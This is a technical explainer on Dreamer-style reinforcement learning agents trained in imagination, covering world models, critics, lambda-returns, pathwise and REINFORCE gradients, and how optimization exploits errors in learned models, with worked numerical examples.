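# Actors trained in imagination through learned world models and critics, and how they exploit model errors

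## World models, critics and actors trained in imagination

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Most methods learn directly from experience in the environment and need a great deal of it. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that leading methods of this kind need millions of frames of an Atari game, many days of play at normal speed, to reach a level that people reach in minutes. An agent needs less real experience if it can practise inside a learned model of its environment. It collects some real experience, fits a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and trains its behaviour on trajectories the network generates. Researchers call the network a world model and the procedure training in imagination. The best-known agents of this type are the four generations of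 Dreamer.

The saving comes with a risk. A network trained on finite data will have errors, and training an actor to increase predicted reward steers it toward errors that overestimate reward as readily as toward real improvements. Predicted reward can then rise while the reward earned in the environment stalls or falls.

Researchers do not agree on what a world model should predict or how to build one, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026). The paper traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) separates explicit world models, which an agent can run forward step by step, from implicit ones, which are predictive regularities in a large network without a separate dynamics function.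 Dreamer's world model is explicit.

### States, rewards and returns

Suppose a simulated walker, with two legs and a torso in a physics program, should move forward quickly without falling. Its state is everything that affects what happens to it next, including the angle and speed of each joint and the height and tilt of the torso. An action is a set of torques at the hips, knees and ankles. After each action, the program returns a new state and a number called the reward, which might be 1 for a full-speed upright step, less for a shuffle and 0 for a fall. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, usually by giving every possible action a probability and drawing one.

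One fast step is worth little if the next is a fall, so the quantity to maximize is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on. A discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, shrinks each later reward:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A walker that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. That is 10 for γ = 0.9 and about 333 for γ = 0.997, the value that *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) uses for Dreamer 3. With a discount so close to 1, a fall three hundred steps away still noticeably lowers the current return.

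The realized return is the total reward the walker collects in the physics program. The imagined return is the total that learned networks predict for the same policy. The return gap is the imagined return minus the realized return, for the same starting states. Training in imagination optimizes the agent for imagined return, although its designers want a high realized return.

### The parts of a Dreamer-style agent

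In the first Dreamer's control tasks, the agent received only camera images. A single image of a walker shows its pose but not its speed, so the agent needs a summary of what it has seen so far. Dreamer's summary, called the latent state, consists of a memory that the network carries from step to step and a code for the current moment. The table lists the parts of Dreamer 3.

| Part | Input | Output | Runs during imagination |
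|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Memory and current observation | Code for the current moment | No |
| Sequence model | Previous memory, code and action | New memory | Yes |
| Dynamics predictor | Memory alone | Predicted code | Yes, in place of the encoder |
| Reward predictor | Latent state | Reward | Yes |
| Continue predictor | Latent state | Whether the episode goes on | Yes |
| Decoder | Latent state | Reconstructed observation | No |
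| Critic | Latent state | Expected return under the current actor | Yes |
| Actor | Latent state | Probabilities of actions | Yes |

The first six rows make up the world model and are trained together on recorded sequences. The decoder learns to rebuild the image from the latent state, which forces the latent state to keep the information in the image. The dynamics predictor learns to predict, from memory alone, the code that the encoder will produce from the image. If its predictions are good, they can replace the encoder's output when there is no image, which makes imagination possible. Because all of this training compares predictions with recorded experience, the loss doesn't penalize bad predictions about movements the walker has never made.

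### The training cycle

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, set out the cycle for the first Dreamer:

1. A few episodes of random actions start a dataset of observations, actions and rewards.
2. The agent draws stretches of this record, encodes each moment in them as a latent state, and adjusts the world model to predict the record better.
3. From every one of those latent states the actor and the world model generate an imagined rollout. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and its reward, and the two alternate up to a fixed number of steps, the imagination horizon.
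4. The critic moves toward the returns computed on these rollouts, and the actor moves toward actions that raise them. The world model stays frozen.
5. After a number of such updates the actor controls the real environment for an episode, with some added noise for exploration, and the new experience joins the dataset.
6. The agent goes back to step 2.

Because rollouts begin at states that the walker really visited, the first imagined steps stay near the data. Every later step takes the model's own last prediction as its input, and an actor that has changed since the recording will steer into new states. Freezing the world model in step 4 prevents the actor's update from making the model's predictions more optimistic, but the update can still favor actions for which those predictions are already too optimistic.

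Step 5 provides the data to correct the model's errors. If the actor comes to favour a lunge that the model overrates, the walker tries the lunge and falls, and the fall enters the dataset. Murphy gives this as the reason to interleave the two kinds of learning. A policy trained against a model that is fitted only once may query it at states for which the agent has no data, and learn the wrong thing from the unreliable predictions. The correction comes only after the agent has acted on the mistake, and an agent that learns from a fixed dataset never gets it.

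### The lambda-return

Dreamer 3 imagines only 16 steps at a time, but its actor is trained to maximize return over a much longer horizon. For a walker with a steady reward and a discount of 0.997, those steps contain about 5 percent of the discounted return, and the critic has to estimate the rest.

There is a choice about when to hand over to it. An estimate of the return can take one predicted reward and then the critic's value of the next state, or add up predicted rewards to the end of the rollout and only then turn to the critic. The early handover rests almost wholly on the critic. A late one leans on many steps of predicted dynamics and rewards, whose errors accumulate. The lambda-return is a weighted average over all the handover points, and a number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the later ones get. With the indexing of the first Dreamer, in which the critic judges the state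 that follows the reward, the recursive formula is

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\big), \qquad R^\lambda_T = v(s_T)$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ is 1 while the predicted episode goes on and 0 once it ends, and $v$ is the critic's value.

Take a three-step rollout of the walker from $s_1$ to $s_4$. The predicted rewards are 1, 1 and 2, the critic gives 8, 10 and 10 to $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$, the episode does not end, and for easy arithmetic γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The calculation runs backwards from $R^\lambda_4 = 10$:

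- $R^\lambda_3 = 2 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 10) = 11$
- $R^\lambda_2 = 1 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 11) = 10.45$
- $R^\lambda_1 = 1 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 10.45) \approx 9.30$

The weighted average gives the same result. The estimates that use the critic's value after one, two and three rewards are 8.2, 10 and 10.81, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

The critic might instead overestimate $s_4$. If the walker ends the rollout in a steep forward lean that resembles the fastest strides in the dataset, and the critic values that state at 14 when the correct value is 10, $R^\lambda_1$ rises from 9.30 to 10.03. The movement then wrongly ranks above an alternative with a correct lambda-return of 9.8. The error is larger near the end of the rollout, where $R^\lambda_3$ rises from 11 to 14.6. These later errors also affect the first Dreamer's actor, which maximizes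 the sum of lambda-returns over all the states of the rollout.

### Two ways to improve the actor

Given a rollout and its lambda-returns, training can update the actor using either of two signals. One is the pathwise gradient. An action determines the next latent state, which determines the predicted reward and the critic's value, and these determine the return. Each step is differentiable, so backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives through a neural network, can work back from the return to the action and find which way to change each torque to raise the predicted return. Training then adjusts the actor so that its torques move slightly in that direction.

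The other signal, the REINFORCE gradient, does not require differentiating through the model. The actor samples a torque and the rollout yields a return. Training then makes that torque more probable if the return exceeds the critic's estimate for the state, and less probable if it falls short. For the walker's knee, the pathwise gradient is a slope, the change in return per unit of extra torque. REINFORCE gives only a score for the sampled torque, so it needs many samples to build up the same information.

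The first Dreamer used the pathwise gradient, while Dreamer 3 uses REINFORCE for both continuous and discrete actions. The pathwise gradient relies on the slopes of learned networks and REINFORCE relies on the scores they output, so errors in the networks affect both methods. The choice between them may still matter because a network can output accurate values but have inaccurate slopes.

### A policy trained in advance, or a search at every step

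Dreamer's actor learns in advance, so when it controls the walker it maps the latent state to an action in a single pass, without looking ahead in the model. *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control* (2021) calls this kind of network an amortized policy, because training on diverse data works out good behaviour once and each later decision then takes little compute.

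A decision-time planner uses the same kind of model to search for a good sequence of actions from the current state at each real step. It executes the first action, observes the result and searches again. PlaNet, the agent in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), does this with the cross-entropy method. It draws many random sequences of torques from a bell-shaped distribution and runs each through the world model. It scores each sequence by the sum of its predicted rewards, keeps the best few, refits the distribution to them and draws again. Over several rounds, the distribution narrows to a plan. PlaNet has no policy network, and because it also has no critic, its scores leave out rewards beyond the planning horizon.

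*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) distinguishes background planning, which uses the model to update a policy, from decision-time planning, which uses it to select actions. Many agents combine the two, for instance by training a policy to imitate a planner or by having a policy propose action sequences for the planner to refine. According to Murphy, searching at every step is much slower than using a policy, but it tailors the action to the current state and can adapt to a new reward function without retraining, while a policy has to generalize from its training states.

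A planner can correct a mistake at the next step, because it replans from a fresh observation after each action. An actor's mistake is stored in its weights and recurs in every similar state until further training removes it. The planner also exploits model errors, though, because it keeps the action sequences that score highest, including any whose scores the model overestimates. PlaNet's search does this with no penalty for straying from the training data.

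### What model exploitation means

Model exploitation occurs when optimization raises the imagined return by using errors in the world model or critic, while the realized return stays the same or falls. (Some writers use the term neutrally for any use of a learned model.) An inaccurate model isn't enough to cause it, because only errors that bear on reward matter. A world model may always predict the walker's shadow badly without affecting the actor. If the imagined return for a good movement is too low, the actor avoids it and the walker loses an opportunity. If the imagined return for a bad movement is too high, optimization selects it, and it appears more and more often in the rollouts. Even if the errors average to zero over all movements, they need not do so over the movements the actor prefers.

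An actor can exploit model errors through gradient ascent on a wrong prediction, without any cunning. Even random initial weights can produce such predictions. In Dreamer 3, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues noticed that the reward predictor and critic could predict large rewards before they had learned anything, which delayed the start of learning. They alleviated the problem by initially setting the output weights of both networks to zero.

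### From Dyna to Dreamer 4

The idea is much older than the networks that made it work on images. Sutton (1990) presented Dyna in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. Dyna agents train a policy by running one learning process alternately on real experience and on experience imagined with a learned model of the world. Like Dreamer, they act without planning between perception and action. Sutton described the learned models as "ofttimes incorrect" in the abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991). Schmidhuber (1990) described recurrent networks that learn a differentiable model of the environment, including future reward, in *An on-line algorithm for dynamic reinforcement learning and planning in reactive environments*. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*,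 his model and controller networks could learn in parallel, and he used "adaptive randomness" to counter the problems this caused.

Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, extended backpropagation through a learned model to stochastic policies and environments. They expected their models to be inaccurate, so they used them only to compute derivatives along trajectories the agent had actually experienced. The first Dreamer gave up this safeguard and backpropagated through imagined trajectories. It used the same type of latent world model as PlaNet but replaced the planner with an actor and a critic. On 20 visual control tasks, it averaged 823 points after 5 million environment steps, while the best model-free agent averaged 786 after 100 million.

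Dreamer 2 made the latent codes discrete and, by Murphy's account, was the first agent trained in imagination to outperform humans at Atari games. Dreamer 3 handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration and collected diamonds in Minecraft without human data. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), collected no new experience to correct its world model, which learned from a fixed dataset of about 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft. Its actor first learned to imitate those players, then improved in imagination. It obtained diamonds without practicing in the game itself.

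These successes show that exploitation does not generally prevent actors from succeeding, but they don't show how large it is or what causes it. It is unclear from the scores alone whether errors do harm through the model's gradients or its outputs, and whether switching from the pathwise gradient to REINFORCE removes the harm when everything else stays the same. Before blaming the actor for harm that may come from the model, researchers need to measure the return gap in trained agents and test an actor and a planner on the same model. Remedies also provide evidence. If an actor improves once training penalizes it for departing from a frozen imitation of the recorded behaviour, its earlier trouble probably arose outside the data. The hardest question is what the actor has learned. An actor trained on predicted reward may come to pursue high predictions themselves, even where it could distinguish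 them from real reward, or it may only repeat the kinds of movement that once scored well.

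## How the gradient reaches the actor, and where errors enter it

During imagination, the actor learns only through the world model and the critic. Under the pathwise gradient, it learns from the derivatives of the reward predictor, the dynamics and the critic. Training fits the outputs of these models to targets, but in most agents no loss term compares their derivatives with the true ones.

### The gradient for one step

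Take the walker in state $s$. The actor, with weights $\theta$, sets the knee torque $a = \pi(s;\theta)$. The dynamics give the next state $s' = f(s,a)$, the step earns a reward $r(s,a)$, and the critic's value $v(s')$ stands for everything after that. The imagined return is $r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')$. Torque affects it by two routes. It changes the reward of this step directly, for instance if the task charges for effort, and it moves the walker into a slightly different next state, which has a different value. The chain rule adds the two:

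$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[r + \gamma v(s')\big] = \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial a} + \gamma\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial s'}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right)\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

Suppose one more unit of torque at a walker's knee lowers reward by 0.2 and raises the walker's speed by 0.5, one more unit of speed adds 2 to later reward, and γ = 0.9. The derivative of return with respect to torque is then −0.2 + 0.9 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.7, so training raises the torque. If the learned dynamics model predicts that the torque raises speed by only 0.1, the derivative becomes −0.02 and training lowers the torque, even though the reward predictor and the critic are both exactly right.

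A real state has many components, so ∂f/∂a is a Jacobian, a table with one slope for each pairing of a state variable with a joint. In Dreamer, the reward predictor and the critic take only the latent state as input, so both routes from torque to return pass through the Jacobian of the dynamics. Hafner and colleagues give this as the reason a critic of states is enough for the first Dreamer. A critic that scores state-action pairs has its own action slope and doesn't need a dynamics model to supply one.

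### Longer rollouts

Over a rollout of $H$ steps, an early action affects the return many times, because it changes every later state and, through those states, every later action. Two Jacobians describe one step of this. $B_t = \partial f/\partial a$ is the effect of the action at step $t$ on the next state. $A_t = \partial f/\partial s + (\partial f/\partial a)(\partial \pi/\partial s)$ is the effect of the state at step $t$ on the next one, including the part that runs through the actor's changed response. Backpropagation starts at the end of the rollout with the critic's slope, $g_H = \partial v/\partial s_H$, and works backwards:

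$$g_t = \rho_t + \gamma\, g_{t+1} A_t, \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \left(\frac{\partial r_k}{\partial a_k} + \gamma\, g_{k+1} B_k\right)\frac{\partial \pi(s_k;\theta)}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $J$ is the imagined return and $\rho_t$ is the slope of the reward at step $t$ with respect to the state, again including the actor's response. With $H = 1$ this is the one-step formula. Written out in full, the slope that the first action receives is

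$$g_1 = \rho_1 + \gamma \rho_2 A_1 + \gamma^2 \rho_3 A_2 A_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\frac{\partial v}{\partial s_H}\, A_{H-1}\cdots A_2 A_1$$

The gradient from a reward two steps later is multiplied by two more Jacobians. The critic's slope, which stands in for the gradient of all reward beyond the horizon, is multiplied by the longest product of Jacobians. The lambda-return is a weighted average of several such estimates, so its gradient is the same weighted average of their gradients.

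### Random actions and random states

The derivation assumed an actor that always gives the same torque in the same state. Dreamer's actor draws its torque at random, and the world model draws part of the next latent state at random too. Backpropagation has no derivative for a random draw as such. Reparameterization supplies one: the agent first draws a noise number from a fixed distribution and then computes the action as an ordinary function of that number and the network's outputs. For continuous actions the first Dreamer uses

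$$a = \tanh\big(\mu(s) + \sigma(s)\,\epsilon\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

where the actor outputs μ and σ, and the tanh function keeps the torque between −1 and 1. With μ = 0.3, σ = 0.2 and a drawn ε of 0.5, the torque is tanh(0.4), about 0.38. If ε stays at 0.5 and μ rises by 0.01, the torque rises by about 0.0086, and this ratio is the derivative that backpropagation needs. Near the torque limit the signal almost disappears. When μ + σε equals 3, the same change in μ moves the torque by only 0.0001.

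The same technique works for latent states, with the noise as one more input to $f$. The formulas above then hold for each draw of the noise, and averaging over many draws estimates the gradient of the expected imagined return. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (Deb, Wright and Banerjee, 2026) applies the technique to a diffusion model, which produces the next state by removing noise from a random starting point in a series of small steps. With all the random numbers fixed, the next state is a deterministic function of state and action, and the paper backpropagates through the denoising steps, a reward predictor and a final critic.

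A discrete choice changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative. For discrete actions, the first Dreamer uses the straight-through gradient, which treats the sampled choice as if it were its own probability. This gradient can be biased. For example, suppose $z$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and a later network computes $z^2$. The average of $z^2$ is $p$, so its true derivative with respect to $p$ is 1. The straight-through gradient uses the derivative $2z$, whose average is $2p$. This average is 0.2 when $p$ is 0.1 and 1.8 when $p$ is 0.9, and it is correct only at $p = 0.5$.

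### The SVG family

Heess and colleagues number their stochastic value gradient (SVG) algorithms by how many steps of the dynamics the gradient crosses. SVG(0) uses no model. Its gradient is the derivative of a state–action critic with respect to the action, times ∂a/∂θ. SVG(1) is the one-step formula, with one dynamics Jacobian and a critic of states. SVG(∞) has no critic and runs the recursion back through a whole finite episode. The one-step formula ignores how new actor weights change later actions, but summing its contributions over every state of the trajectory accounts for that effect.

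By extension, SVG(H) refers to a rollout of $H$ steps followed by a critic. *On the model-based stochastic value gradient for continuous reinforcement learning* (Amos, Stanton and colleagues, 2020) also applies the label to Dreamer's actor update, and shows that soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm, updates its actor by SVG(0) with a bonus for randomness. The horizon therefore controls how much the actor's update relies on the model rather than the critic, as Clavera, Fu and Abbeel (2020) describe in *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic*. When they set $H$ to 0 in their own agent, its performance dropped severely, so the model's slopes carried information that their critic lacked.

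SVG and Dreamer take derivatives at different states. SVG takes a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$, infers the noise that would have produced it, and evaluates the derivatives there. If the model has the form $s' = \hat f(s,a) + \xi$, the inferred noise $\xi$ is the recorded next state minus the predicted one. It absorbs the whole prediction error, and because it is only added, it doesn't appear in the Jacobian, so only the error in the derivatives remains. Dreamer moves to the model's own predicted state at every step, so it may take derivatives at states the real walker would never have reached, but it can evaluate actions that nobody has tried. SVG(1) reuses old transitions by weighting each one by how much more likely the current actor is to choose the recorded action than the earlier actor was, which Clavera and colleagues criticize for adding variance.

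Heess and colleagues compared backpropagating along real trajectories with backpropagating along trajectories from a learned model. In their task, a simulated hand drags a ball by a spring and gets a reward only at the end of 1,000 time steps. SVG(∞) learned the task easily along real trajectories but made little progress along the model's, which they attribute to accumulated prediction error. Dreamer 3 imagines only 16 steps, so this failure is weak evidence about short rollouts.

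Inaccurate slopes still harmed SVG even though it used real trajectories. On a three-link swimmer, Heess and colleagues shrank the dynamics network from 20 hidden units per state variable to 10 and then 5. SVG(∞), which multiplies Jacobians along the whole episode, got much worse, while SVG(1), which uses one Jacobian and a critic, still worked with 5. When they shrank the critic instead, on a cart-pole task, SVG(1) got less worse than an algorithm that relies entirely on the critic's action slope. The critic seems to have compensated for a weak dynamics model in the first experiment, and the dynamics model for a weak critic in the second.

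### Four places where error enters

The learned parts of the formula are the reward predictor, the dynamics model and the critic. Each can give a wrong output, and its slope can be wrong even where the output is nearly right.

| Network | Wrong output | Wrong slope |
|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor | An imagined step scores too high or too low | Extra torque raises predicted reward at the wrong rate |
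| Dynamics | The rollout drifts to states that the real walker would not reach | Torque has the wrong effect on later states |
| Critic | The end of the rollout scores too high or too low | A final state outranks its neighbours without being better |

The REINFORCE gradient uses the outputs column. The pathwise gradient uses the slopes column and one entry from the outputs column, drift in the dynamics, because drift determines where the slopes are taken. If no episode ends early, the pathwise gradient does not depend on the output values of the reward predictor and the critic, only on their slopes. A reward predictor that is 0.01 too high everywhere raises the value of every state by 0.01/(1 − γ), or 3.3 at a discount of 0.997, but leaves the actor's update unchanged. The output values do affect the gradient when episodes can end early. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026), a recipe for training a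 simulated humanoid robot to follow recorded motions, uses an objective that multiplies each reward and the final critic value by a predicted probability of survival. An inflated critic then makes any action that improves predicted survival look more valuable than it is.

Clavera and colleagues put the dependence on slopes into a lemma. For a learned model $\hat f$ and a learned critic $\hat Q$ of state–action pairs, and under smoothness assumptions,

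$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta J - \nabla_\theta \hat J\big\| \le c_1(H)\,\epsilon_f + c_2(H)\,\epsilon_Q$$

where $\epsilon_f$ is the largest error in the model's derivatives along the rollout and $\epsilon_Q$ is the error in the critic's derivative at its end. The bound has no separate term for how well the model predicts states or the critic predicts returns. Prediction error counts only because $\epsilon_f$ and $\epsilon_Q$ compare slopes at imagined states with true slopes at real ones. The lemma takes the reward function as known, so an agent with a learned reward predictor has one more term to worry about.

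A critic that approximates the true value function well may still approximate its gradient poorly. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) points this out and considers the problem particularly severe for networks built from rectifiers, units whose output follows straight lines with a kink between them. Critics usually learn by reducing the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value of a state and the next reward plus the discounted value that follows. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) finds that the bias in the policy gradient depends on how the critic's error changes with the action, so its algorithm trains the critic to reduce the gradient of the temporal-difference error with respect to the action. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) extends the idea to critics that predict a distribution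 of returns.

Both fixes depend on a dynamics model that may itself be wrong. An action changes the next state, so computing the slope of the temporal-difference error requires differentiating the model, and errors in the model's Jacobian pass into the critic's slope. To train the dynamics on slopes directly, *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) added a loss on directional derivatives, estimated from neighbouring recorded points. This sped up learning on a simulated walker, but the search for neighbours took so much computation that the paper kept ordinary prediction of states several steps ahead as its default.

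### A critic with good values and bad slopes

A one-dimensional example shows how far values and slopes can come apart. In some fixed state the true value of action $a$ is $a - a^2$, which peaks at $a = 0.5$. A critic has learned this curve except for a small ripple:

$$\hat Q(a) = a - a^2 + 0.02\,\sin(50a)$$

At $a = 0.2$ the true value is 0.160 and the critic gives 0.149, an error of about 0.01. The true slope is 1 − 2a = 0.60. The ripple adds 0.02 × 50 × cos(10), or −0.84, which makes the critic's slope −0.24. The ripple's amplitude is only 0.02, but its maximum slope is 50 times that.

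An actor that always outputs exactly 0.2 would therefore lower its action when it should raise it. Gradient ascent stops near $a = 0.171$. As the action falls from 0.2 to that point, the critic's value rises from 0.149 to 0.157 while the true value falls from 0.160 to 0.142, which is a small example of model exploitation. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) raises the same possibility for reinforcement learning in general, that an aggressive actor might exploit "spurious, large gradients in the critic". The ripple does much less harm to a method that compares the critic's values over the whole range of actions, because the critic's highest value is near $a = 0.53$, where the true value is 0.249 against a best possible 0.25.

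Now suppose the actor draws its action from a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. It then climbs the average of $\hat Q$ over the draws instead of $\hat Q$ itself. The ripple repeats every 0.126, so the draws cover several peaks and troughs, which nearly cancel. Averaging multiplies a ripple of frequency $k$ by $e^{-(k\sigma)^2/2}$, here about four millionths. The slope of the averaged critic at 0.2 is therefore 0.60, the correct value.

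Two estimators can find that slope from random draws. The pathwise estimator takes the critic's slope at each drawn action, 1 − 2a + cos(50a), and averages. REINFORCE uses only the critic's height and multiplies it by how far the action fell from the mean:

$$\frac{\big(\hat Q(a) - b\big)\,(a - 0.2)}{0.1^2}$$

The baseline $b$ can be any constant without changing the average, and here it is 0.15, the critic's mean value over the draws. Both estimators average to about 0.60. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, derive the two in general and show that each gives the correct gradient of the same expectation, under mild conditions. They differ in how widely single draws scatter, which shows once the ripple gets finer at the same height:

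| Error in the critic | Mean of either estimator | Variance of one pathwise draw | Variance of one REINFORCE draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.02 sin(50a) | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.02 sin(200a) | 0.60 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

At a frequency of 200, the ripple's slope ranges from −4 to +4, and this slope affects every pathwise draw. REINFORCE draws depend on the ripple's height, not its slope, and the height hasn't changed. Getting the average to within about 0.1 takes about 800 pathwise draws, compared with about 50 at the lower frequency. REINFORCE needs about 80 at either frequency.

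Mohamed and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged a cosine over a Gaussian, with the variance of the pathwise estimator growing as the cosine's frequency increased. They note that in machine learning the function is usually being trained too, which is like changing the cosine's frequency over time. The better estimator early in a run may therefore not be the better one later.

REINFORCE does not fix the critic's errors, though. If the actor's spread narrows from 0.1 to 0.01, as happens when an actor grows more deterministic with training, the draws no longer cover a full ripple, and the slope of the averaged critic at 0.2 becomes −0.14. With enough draws, both estimators converge on this slope and push the action the wrong way. The ripple averaged out earlier because the actions were more spread out, which would have helped any estimator. The choice of estimator changes the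 noise in the update and, with the straight-through gradient, its bias, but not the imagined objective that the actor is trained to maximize.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and Goldblum, 2026) shows that zero-mean noise in the reward leaves REINFORCE unbiased and adds variance that shrinks with more rollouts. A trained reward predictor, however, usually makes the same error every time a rollout passes through the same state, so more rollouts don't remove the resulting bias in the gradient.

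### How errors in the dynamics multiply

The gradient contains a product of the dynamics model's Jacobians, so small errors in them compound over time. Suppose the state has one component and the true Jacobian is 1.0 at every step, so a nudge to the state persists unchanged, but the learned Jacobian is 1.1. If the model is exact at a recorded state, its next prediction from any state within 0.01 of it is off by at most 0.001, which would barely affect the training loss. The effect of an action on the state 15 steps later is a product of 15 such factors, which is 1.0 under the true dynamics but $1.1^{15}$, about 4.2, under the model. After 32 steps, the model gives about 21. A learned Jacobian of 0.9 would instead shrink the 15-step effect to about a fifth of its true value.

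Later terms grow more than earlier ones, so they get too much weight in the gradient. If every term grew by the same factor, the error would only lengthen the actor's step, and modern optimizers rescale steps anyway. Suppose a lunge loses 2 units of reward now and gains 1 unit at step 15. The true slope, ignoring the discount, is −1. The inflated Jacobian multiplies the later gain by 4.2, so the computed slope is −2 + 4.2 = +2.2, and the actor learns to lunge.

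Chen derives the general form for many dimensions. Let $x_t$ be the sensitivity of the state at step $t$ to the actor's weights, and let hats mark the model's versions of each quantity. Written step by step, the error $e_t = \hat x_t - x_t$ starts at zero and follows the rule

$$e_{t+1} = \hat A_t\, e_t + (\hat A_t - A_t)\,x_t + (\hat B_t - B_t)\,P_t + \hat B_t\,(\hat P_t - P_t)$$

where $P_t = \partial\pi/\partial\theta$ is the actor's own derivative at step $t$. The differences $\hat A_t - A_t$ and $\hat B_t - B_t$ are the model's errors in the two Jacobians. The difference $\hat P_t - P_t$ comes from drift: the imagined state is not the real one, so even the actor's derivative belongs to the wrong place. Through $\hat A_t\, e_t$, every earlier error passes on through the model's own dynamics, which may amplify it or damp it. Chen draws two lessons. Jacobian errors matter only where imagined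 rollouts go and where the later dynamics magnify them, and a small one-step prediction error does not imply a small gradient error.

Small model errors can reverse the gradient. *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the true and model-based policy gradients for a simple system had opposite signs over large regions, even where the model error was negligible. A similar calculation shows that this can happen near an optimum. Let the next state be $s + a$, the action $\theta s$ and the reward minus the square of the next state, so the best θ is −1. At θ = −0.99 and $s = 1$, the next state is 0.01 and the true gradient is −0.02. A model that predicts $0.98s + a$ puts the next state at −0.01 and the gradient at +0.02. Both gradients are small this close to the optimum, so little reward is lost. The paper argues that the sign still matters more than the size, because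 optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient.

This reversal is a property of the imagined return, so REINFORCE with the same model would reproduce it on average. *World Models*, a 2026 survey, notes more generally that where the dynamics are inaccurate in regions the policy visits, the gradient may lead to behaviour that works only inside the model.

Experiments support the concern that long products of Jacobians harm the gradient, though they do not always show which error is responsible. Clavera and colleagues used a double integrator, a point mass pushed by a force, because its exact policy gradient is known. With a learned model, the gradient error first fell as the horizon grew, since the discount left less weight on an inaccurate critic, and then rose as model errors came to dominate. Amos and colleagues varied the horizon of a full agent on simulated robots. A one-legged hopper averaged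 2,852 points with a horizon of 2 and −2,511 with a horizon of 10. A four-legged ant fell from 4,473 to 1,389, while a swimmer fell only from 350 to 303. They used a single deterministic dynamics model and retuned only the schedule for the actor's randomness at each horizon, so some of the drop may come from settings they did not retune. The scores also do not distinguish the effect of wrong Jacobians from that of rollouts that had drifted.

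Recent work on humanoid robots has successfully backpropagated through longer rollouts than that. *SuperMimic* (2026) imagines 32 steps, longer than the recorded windows used to fit its model, and reports that rollouts stay stable indefinitely, because fitting over several steps trains the model to correct its own errors. However, a rollout can stay stable and plausible and still respond wrongly to a change in torque. Chen has better evidence of accuracy. He compared the model's gradients with the simulator's and found them accurate over the horizon on which the policy acts. He also found that training the same network to copy a perfect teacher took at least as many updates as training it with the imagined gradient, which suggests that gradient quality was not what limited training.

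Chen's setting is favourable because 4,096 simulated robots supply fresh data throughout and the world model has some of the simulator's structure built in. The model predicts a change in velocity and computes the new position from it, apart from a small learned correction. This structure was meant to give better Jacobians. Removing both the structure and the mirror-image training data barely changed the time to reach the target return (1,428 iterations against 1,422, over three seeds) and lowered the return at which training settled from 0.860 to 0.854.

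### Why the critic inherits the model's errors

In a Dreamer-style agent, the critic learns from lambda-returns computed on imagined rollouts, so it isn't an independent check on the world model. Even a critic that fits these returns perfectly learns the value of the current actor in the imagined world.

A small error in the world model can become a large one in the critic. Suppose the walker earns 1 per upright step, has a 1 percent chance of falling at each step, and earns nothing after a fall. With a discount of 0.997, its true value is 1/(1 − 0.997 × 0.99), or about 77. If the world model predicts a 0.5 percent chance of falling, the imagined value is about 125, so an error of half a percentage point per step makes the critic's estimate 62 percent too high. The critic's training loss doesn't reveal the error, because the rollouts that supply its targets contain the same mistake. A longer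 rollout doesn't help either, since it replaces the critic's estimate with predictions that have the same flaw.

Training the actor by REINFORCE does not remove its dependence on the model's accuracy. *Koopman Dreamer* (2026), an agent whose latent dynamics follow a constrained linear form, sends no actor gradients into the world model. The paper notes that the critic's and actor's targets still depend directly on the model's accuracy over long rollouts. *DynaMimic* (2026), which trains a humanoid through a physics-based model with the pathwise gradient, fits its critic to imagined lambda-returns and caps these targets at a fixed maximum. The cap limits how far the critic's overestimates can feed back into its later targets, but it does not correct errors below the maximum.

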